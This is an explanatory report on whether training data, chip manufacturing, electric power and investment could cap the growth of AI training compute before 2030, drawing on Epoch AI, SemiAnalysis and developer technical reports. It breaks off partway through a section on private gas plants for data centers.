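# Will data, chips, power or capital limit AI scaling before 2030?

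## What would it take for AI scaling to continue to 2030?

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computation, and usually with more data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, finds that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because chips improved. At that rate, it grows more than a thousandfold in five years. Continued growth requires more training text, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one of them could end it before 2030.

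The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. Each H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), so together they could have done about 1e26 FLOP in that time. By Epoch AI's figures, the run used 4e25 FLOP, or 40% of that. Such a gap is normal because chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other.

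After training, a model also uses computation each time it answers a user, which is called inference. Training is a one-time expense for each model, while spending on inference grows with use. Both run on a mixture of chips of very different speeds, which analysts add up in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses the rated speed at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that chips process quickly. Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from this rating.

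Developers pay for larger training runs because these have so far produced better models. According to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI, training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation across the field in scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The relationship is closer when one developer scales up its own training recipe. Public test scores showed little sign of the disappointing gains that journalists, citing researchers at leading labs, had reported. GPT-4.5, one of the first models beyond GPT-4's scale, scored about 20% higher on GPQA than GPT-4o, whereas a tenfold increase in compute had typically brought 14%. Epoch AI did concede that each further increase in scale has become harder to achieve.

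### Three rates of growth

People arguing about a slowdown often mix up the size of one training run, the computing power one company controls, and the total computing power that the world's chip factories produce. These three quantities grow at different speeds.

The largest training runs are growing fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

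OpenAI provides the best record of a single company's growth because no other leading developer has disclosed its capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data-center power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power tripled each year, while computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more per watt. Much of this capacity is not used for headline training runs. In 2025 about half of it served users, and in 2024 most of the capacity used for research went to experiments. Growth seems to have continued at a similar pace since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, which would mean about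 another fourfold increase in computing power.

The world's supply of AI computing power grows more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures.

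OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their AI compute faster than the world total only while their share is small. Together they probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the chip industry does.

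Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasted. If runs stay the same length and installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales now do, fivefold annual growth in the compute used per run would double that share every year, to 80% in 2030. Fourfold growth would bring it to 26%. Which of these trends people expect to continue matters a good deal, because it is hard to imagine one run using 80% of the world's AI chips while several rivals compete for them, whereas using 26% would only be difficult.

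### The 2e29 projection

Epoch AI's August 2024 study, the benchmark for this debate, assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. The largest known training runs at the time had used about 5e25 FLOP, so six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 2e29 FLOP, 4⁶ or 4,096 times as much. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took 2e25 FLOP. A 2030 model would therefore use about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

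To assess whether anyone could assemble such a run, the study estimated how much power and how many chips would exist in 2030, and what share of each one developer could use in a single run, generally between 10% and 40%. It converted that share into FLOP for runs of two to nine months. For data, it estimated how large a run the available material could support. It added a fourth limit, latency, which comes from the time signals take to travel. The last column below compares each range with the 2e29 target.

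| Limit | What sets it | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecast growth of US data centers | 2e28 to 2e30 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chips | Factory capacity for AI processors and their memory | 1e29 to 5e30 | 0.5 to 25 |
| Data | Usable text, images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 | 0.3 to 1,000 |
| Latency | Delays inside and between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 | 15 to 500 |

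Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP were likely to be feasible, with power the first constraint to bind and chips the next. Its estimates hardly support a stronger claim, because 2e29 FLOP is in the middle of the range for power on a logarithmic scale, and the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are all below it.

Latency is the only constraint whose limit is far above the target. A model must finish one batch of training data and update itself before it can start the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in sequence, forward and then back. On 2024 hardware, one multiplication step took at least 14 microseconds, including the exchange of results among the eight chips of a server. Each layer needs eight such steps per batch, which take at least about 110 microseconds in total. This delay hardly matters today, but larger models have more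 layers and need more data, and therefore more batches. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each one adds little. Latency would limit a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of a word) to about 6e31 FLOP. Slower links between servers can lower this limit, and engineers could raise it again with bigger servers or more direct connections.

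The study assessed whether a 2e29 FLOP training run was technically feasible and explicitly left open whether anyone would pay for one. The chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A year later, *AI in 2030* gave much the same answer. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, reaching about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the findings, commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch's own. Data, chips, power and latency all looked surmountable, and investment had become the largest uncertainty. The report listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. It also included the automation of AI research, which might well push growth above the trend.

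The report also addressed a newer worry, that reasoning models, which compute at length before they answer, would draw chips away from training. It argued that training and inference can substitute for each other, with roughly ten times more of one giving the same quality as ten times more of the other. A lab that spends 100 units on inference and 1 on training could get the same results with 10 units on each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. A lab that expands inference therefore has reason to expand training too. The report acknowledged that this argument holds only as long as that exchange rate does.

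### Why longer runs cannot supply the growth

Frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs will stop getting longer for economic reasons well before they reach any technical limit.

If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, starting the training run *T* years ahead gives *T* years of computing but ties the run to algorithms and chips that are *T* years old at the finish. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest at *T* = 1/*g*. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.35-fold, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. Epoch AI accordingly puts the limit on run length at 8.6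 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. It expects the trend toward longer runs to reach that limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

If training runs stop getting longer, the fivefold annual growth in training compute loses a factor of 1.4 and falls to about 3.6-fold. To keep the old pace, developers would have to make up that factor by expanding their clusters faster. This may already be happening, as *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months, far short of the theoretical limit. If so, Epoch AI's 2024 projection needs adjusting, because its central estimate of power demand assumed that runs in 2030 would be three times as long as Llama's 72 days. At the shorter length, a 2e29 FLOP run would need about three times as many chips and as much electrical capacity.

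### Where the largest runs stand

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the largest training run with a published compute figure. The New York Times put it at nearly an octillion operations, or just under 1e27 FLOP, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The previous record was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5e26 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from 5e25 FLOP in August 2024 would reach about 1e27 in the autumn of 2026, so the largest run is almost exactly where the projection put it. Reaching the level projected for 2030 would take another 200-fold increase, or a little under four years of growth at the same pace.

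That match is not strong evidence, because developers of closed models have published very little about their training since early 2025, and outsiders have to estimate from hardware, run length or whatever else is public. Epoch AI grades its own estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even an error of a factor of 3 is equivalent to more than nine months of growth.

In a rare disclosure in early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this count includes post-training, the later stage that builds skills such as reasoning. A reply in the same discussion suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.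 But some of the models covered by the statement advanced the frontier, even though xAI had already passed 1e26 FLOP with Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic evidently made a lot of progress with training runs a tenth the size of the largest. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore slow AI progress less than the compute trend alone suggests, as long as algorithms keep improving.

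## Will AI developers run out of training data?

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. People wrote nearly all of that text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold. If each training run needs more text than the last, developers will eventually run out. Researchers have been trying to predict when this will happen since 2022, and the first date they predicted passed without a shortage.

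### The 2022 and 2024 forecasts

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training datasets, then more than 50% a year, with the stock of available text. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed a test of usefulness, such as editing, peer review or readers' votes. This included books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages, and came to about 9 trillion words. The largest datasets already held 2 trillion. Their summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), put the median date for using up the high-quality text at early or mid-2024, depending on the method. Lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050. They still gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, because they expected developers to learn to use data better.

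The forecast was roughly right about how fast demand for training data would grow, but wrong about supply. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality data.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the revised forecast, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It started from the indexed web, the part that search engines can reach, then subtracted text too poor to train on and gave extra weight to text that models can usefully train on more than once. Two research findings explain most of the increase from the earlier estimate of 10 trillion tokens. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections, which multiplied the high-quality stock by five. Models could also train on the same text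 several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five. Together these findings raise the earlier estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion. Hardly any of the increase came from finding new text, so the size of the stock depends heavily on what developers know how to use.

The paper estimates when a single training run will use all of this stock by combining the historical growth of datasets with a projection based on compute. It gives an 80% chance that this will happen between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

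### How large a run the text can support

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a given amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the whole indexed web contains 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on all of them would have 25 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 25e12 × 500e12, or 7.5e28 FLOP. With 300 trillion tokens, the model would have 15 trillion parameters and training would take 2.7e28 FLOP.

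Because model size grows in proportion to the data, the compute ceiling rises with the square of the token count. The interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens therefore corresponds to 3e27 to 3e29 FLOP. A training run of 2e29 FLOP, the size projected for 2030, would need about 820 trillion tokens.

Developers often train on more text than this. A smaller model trained on extra tokens costs more to train for the same quality, but each answer is cheaper afterwards, which saves money overall when millions of people use it. Such overtraining uses up the stock sooner. Villalobos and colleagues bring the date forward to 2027 if models are trained at five times the Chinchilla ratio, and to 2025 at a hundred times. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a hundredfold. If the largest runs are overtrained that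 much, their developers have already had to go beyond fresh public text.

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argues that newer model designs need more training data. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's parts. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Nesov cites a January 2025 study in which models that used one part in 32 performed best when trained on about six times as many tokens per active parameter as models that used every part. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter best for its Llama 3.1 405B, so Nesov multiplies 40 by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a 4e27 FLOP training run would need 400 trillion tokens, and a 5e28 FLOP run 1,400 trillion.

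The table applies the same formula to each ratio. For mixture-of-experts models it counts only active parameters.

| Training recipe | Tokens per parameter | Largest run on 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 2.7e28 | 7.5e28 | 820 trillion |
| Overtrained fivefold | 100 | 5.4e27 | 1.5e28 | 1,800 trillion |
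| Nesov's sparse model | 240 | 2.3e27 | 6.3e27 | 2,800 trillion |
| Overtrained a hundredfold | 2,000 | 2.7e26 | 7.5e26 | 8,200 trillion |

At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per parameter, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra, at just under 1e27 FLOP, would already need about 200 trillion tokens. That ratio combines two separate measurements, however, so the real optimum may differ. Mixture-of-experts models also gain more capability per operation, so a lower FLOP ceiling reduces capability less than the table suggests.

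Training doesn't have to stop at these ceilings, because a developer can enlarge the model without adding data. In a simple mathematical model by Villalobos and colleagues, this yields gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. These larger models are expensive to run, which is a serious drawback for a company with many users.

### Reading the same text again

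The easiest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. Nesov reports that in 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating a dataset up to about five times was nearly as good as having that many times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Those datasets held less than a trillion tokens. One reader of Nesov's essay suspected that much larger datasets already repeat the same ideas many times, which would leave less to gain from another pass. The 300 trillion estimate already includes repetition, so adding the gain to it would count it twice.

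More recently, Kim and colleagues studied how to train models when compute is plentiful but data is fixed, using only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual recipe, making more passes over the text or using larger models eventually worsened results because the models memorized the text. The researchers prevented this with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times the standard setting. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the combined recipe would need 5.17 times less data than the usual one to match its results. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model one-eighth its size, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit.

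*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with 100 million tokens of training data. With an earlier recipe for repeated data, results improved up to about 1e19 FLOP and then got worse with more compute. Results kept improving when the researchers adjusted the training settings to each model's size and number of passes over the data, and combined models into ensembles. At 1e20 FLOP, perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 14% lower than the earlier recipe's best.

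A fivefold saving in data would raise the ceiling on compute about 25-fold, more than enough for a 2e29 FLOP run. But these experiments used about a millionth of the text in question. Kim and colleagues' extrapolations suggest that the saving persists with larger datasets, but they reach fivefold only in the limit of infinite compute, so a real developer would save less.

### Images, video and private messages

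Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add roughly 400 trillion tokens, raising the total from 500 trillion to 900 trillion. Epoch AI says this would allow training runs ten times larger, but by the formula above, the ceiling rises only about threefold, from 7.5e28 to 2.4e29 FLOP.

The conversion of images and video into tokens is the estimate's weak point. Epoch AI took its figure of 22 tokens per image from an unusually compact encoding, while Chameleon-34B, a model of the time, used 1,024. With Chameleon's encoding, the same images would count as almost fifty times as much data without teaching a model anything more. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little research on whether training on video makes a model better at reasoning or writing, which matters more than the token count. The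 top of its range for data, 2e32 FLOP, also depends on generous assumptions: twice as many images and seconds of video, 100 tokens for each, a doubling of the stock by 2030, and ten passes over the data left after filtering.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps hold about as much private text as the high estimate for the indexed web, enough to delay a shortage by a year and a half. Using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and it is split among several competing companies, so none could train on all of it. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

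### Synthetic data

AI models can write as much text as anyone is willing to pay for, but models trained on it may deteriorate. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Each model saw only a sample of what its predecessor could write, so rare words and facts dropped out, and over the generations the text became uniform and unrealistic, a decline they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that models collapse when synthetic text replaces the human text, but not when it is added to the human text. Developers have strong reasons to keep their human text, so the second case is closer to what they do.

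Even if synthetic text doesn't cause collapse, it still has to teach a model something. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this on more than 1,000 models. Training only on web text that another model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original. On the larger datasets, a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same accuracy in predicting unseen text five to ten times faster than natural text alone, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Mixtures containing textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did show the pattern that collapse theory predicts, even though the study covered only one generation of synthetic data. Generating the text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

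Rephrasing therefore seems to work well as a supplement to human text but poorly as a replacement for it. If synthetic text can make up a third of the mix, adding it to 300 trillion tokens of human text would give 450 trillion, and the ceiling on training compute would rise a little more than twofold. The gain could be larger if the measured speed-up holds at the scale of frontier models.

Nvidia's reports on its Nemotron models show how developers apply this. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had a model rewrite medium-to-high-quality web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it tested synthetic questions and answers by adding them to 100 billion tokens of further training. Scores on GPQA rose from 30.8 to 41.9, but the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. Nvidia had modeled the questions on the training portions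 of public test sets, so some of the gain probably comes from practice with the format.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model may need many attempts to write a program that solves a hard problem, but a computer can test each attempt in seconds. A developer can generate thousands of solutions, discard the failures and train on the rest, which may be better than the model's typical output.

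Reinforcement learning builds this into training. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so compute replaces human text, and the ceilings in the table do not apply to this part of a run. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, and Epoch AI notes that generating its practice games took roughly 100 times as much compute as training the network on them.

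Epoch AI expects generating training data to require less compute for language models. Under the tenfold tradeoff between inference and training described earlier, generating text good enough to train a model with ten times more compute would take about as much compute as the training itself. This would double the total compute needed, causing a delay of six months if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI calls this calculation very speculative.

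Checking is much harder for an essay, a business plan or a new scientific idea. Another model can score the candidates, but if some of its scores are wrong, generating more candidates eventually stops improving the data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia translated foreign-language pages into English to get more good text, and found after training had begun that its automatic quality filters were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk.

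Nesov suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities a model already had from pre-training. In one study he cites, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had a few attempts, but the originals overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If that held generally, reinforcement learning could not make up for a shortage of text. The models in the study were trained for only 150 to 450 steps, however, and developers have greatly expanded the method since. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and agent work, then combined them into DeepSeek-V4. Nvidia used it for reasoning, coding, safety and general conversation. The supply of good problems and reliable ways to check answers may now matter as much to these developers as the supply of text.

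### Has the shortage appeared?

Developers who publish their dataset sizes still train on far less than the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion. The American company Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, an open model, on 17 trillion (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). The largest of these datasets is about a ninth of the estimated stock. It is also smaller than the 36 and 40 trillion tokens that Nesov cites for two models released in 2025, so disclosed datasets have stopped growing for now.

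That could be an early sign of scarcity, but these developers also train with far less compute than the leaders. By the formula above, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 1e25 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's reported total. It used about 670 tokens per active parameter. At the same ratio, a run of 1e27 FLOP would need about 335 trillion tokens, slightly more than the estimated stock. The published datasets are therefore weak evidence of whether the largest developers have enough data.

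Good text is already scarce enough that developers generate their own. Trinity Large's developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 40% of its 20-trillion-token training mix. Baron and colleagues write that the field is entering a data-constrained regime. They cite the 2024 forecast as predicting that data will run out in 2026, but that is the early end of the forecast's range.

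Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They point out that larger models may be less sensitive to data quality, and they did not test synthetic data. They argue that if synthetic data turned out to add little, the main source of progress in pre-training would stall, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

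The shortage is clearest outside English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applied to Epoch AI's 500 trillion tokens, there would be 6.5 trillion Chinese tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek used for one model. Translation can fill part of such a gap. Nvidia translated English documents into twelve priority languages for the Indic training data of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In its tests, a mix with 10% natural and synthetic Indic text brought substantial gains, and further increases in that share helped progressively less.

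## Can enough chips be made, and can they be powered?

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning make limited text go further by using more computation, so they add to the demand for chips. An AI chip needs processors, memory and packaging, and each comes from very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the processors onto silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

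According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the scarcest input to AI chips shifted from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during 2025. From late 2024 to early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and by the second half of 2025 the same four companies were buying almost all of the world's HBM. Processor wafers were easier to get. The four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs.

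### The 2024 chip forecast

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limits on chip supply. It estimated that a 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform 2e15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so 20 million running at 40% of that speed would finish in about 145 days. One developer could probably get about 20% of the world's chips, so the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to have 20 million.

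By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. This implies that they sold about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027. Even if annual sales stayed at their 2026 level, the total would pass 100 million in 2028.

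The 2024 requirement therefore looks easy to meet, though a developer would need nearly 50 million H100-equivalents to finish in two months. Supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Whether the whole industry can keep growing at its current rate until 2030 is much less certain.

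### Wafers and memory

AI companies are running out of wafer capacity to take over from other buyers. Most new AI chips now use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. That shift alone would increase the supply of wafers for AI by more than 40%. Taking all the remaining wafers would then add only another 16%, and any further growth would have to come from new factories or a newer process.

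Chiam and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel. The firm sells its forecasts to the industry and investors. Outsiders can check little of the data behind the forecasts.

TSMC is running its 3-nanometer lines beyond their rated capacity. It cannot install more machines until it builds more cleanroom, the dust-free space where chips are made. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, that when Google asked for more chips for 2026, TSMC could offer only another 5 to 10%.

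Memory supply is at least as tight. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the generation arriving in 2026. A memory maker that switches a production line to HBM therefore gives up three or four bits of phone and PC memory for each bit of HBM it gains. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that makers can earn as much from it as from HBM, or more, which removes their reason to switch.

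Patel says that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so he expects no significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron has suggested it can meet only half to two-thirds of its key customers' demand. All three makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

### The lithography ceiling

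Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the machines that print the chips. The finest patterns on an advanced chip require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it.

Patel estimates that making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips occupies about 3.5 EUV lithography machines for a year. The chips require about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. Each machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year.

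Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to reach about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700, enough to make chips for 200 GW of data centers a year if the machines made nothing else.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use only about a quarter of these chips. But even this output implies slower growth than AI developers are used to. Patel puts the capacity added in 2026 at 20 to 30 GW. Going from 25 GW to 200 GW in four years means growing 1.7-fold a year. Leading chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the computing power added would grow about 2.4-fold a year, close to the current rate. If half of the machines kept making chips for phones, PCs and other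 products, growth would fall to about twofold a year. The largest training runs have been growing faster, at four- to fivefold a year.

Patel deliberately leaves improvements in the machines out of the calculation, although newer ones print much faster than older ones. A new kind of memory with vertically stacked cells could also yield far more bits per pass, but memory makers don't expect it until the end of the decade or later. On the other hand, ASML has to take each machine apart, ship it and rebuild it at the customer's factory, which takes many months, so machines that leave ASML in 2030 will add few chips to that year's output.

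ASML has since begun looking for ways to exceed the 30% capacity increase it had already planned for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). In October 2026 its chief executive said that planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. JPMorgan analysts say the company is considering making more than 110 EUV machines in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. That would exceed Patel's figure for 2030 two years early but would not raise his ceiling much. Making 110 a year from 2028 would add about 50 machines to his 700, enough for another 14 GW of chips a year.

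### How much power a training run needs

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030 starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Without the longer training time, it would need about 17 GW.

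A later forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute puts the largest runs at 4 to 16 GW by 2030, with their power demand growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 MW of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A 6 GW run would need more than six times as much.

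A developer could spread a training run over several sites. The sites would need to exchange results only once per batch of training data, and Google has already trained models this way. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best-supplied US company could assemble about 8 GW of power across the country by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45 GW.

That estimate assumed that US data centers of all kinds would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. SemiAnalysis now expects them to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. At the 2026 pace, the US would add in less than two and a half years the capacity that Epoch AI assumed it would add in six. Demand for power has grown much faster than forecasters expected, so supply is now the harder problem, especially in the US, where 72% of the world's AI compute has gone since 2022.

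### What the US grid can supply

A grid has to meet peak demand, so its operators care about firm capacity, the power they can count on in those hours. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) estimates that the US adds only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Data centers have to share the added capacity with factories and other new users.

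Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year, but grid operators count only a small part of that as firm, because solar farms all stop producing at about the same time and a four-hour battery can't cover a six-hour shortage. Gas plants are more dependable, but the US will add less than 10 GW of them a year in 2026 and 2027. The wait for a gas turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. After subtracting peak demand and the reserves that operators must hold, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find almost no spare capacity in 2026 and a deficit by 2027.

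SemiAnalysis sells this model too, but official figures that its analysts cite also point to a shortage. PJM, the largest US grid operator, fell about 6.5 GW short in its capacity auction for 2027–28, leaving a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warned in 2025 that 13 of its 23 assessment areas could run short of power over the next decade. PJM's result supports the 2027 date for one large region, but NERC's warning covers too long a period to confirm it for the whole country.

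The shortage also lasts only a few hours on a few days of the year. Patel argues that if batteries and backup plants covered those hours, data centers could use the roughly 20% of the US grid (200 GW) that normally sits idle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect regulation and commercial terms to slow this down.

### Private gas plants

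Many AI companies are building gas plants next to their data centers instead of waiting for the grid. This is called behind-the-meter power because the plants are on the customer's side of the electricity meter.

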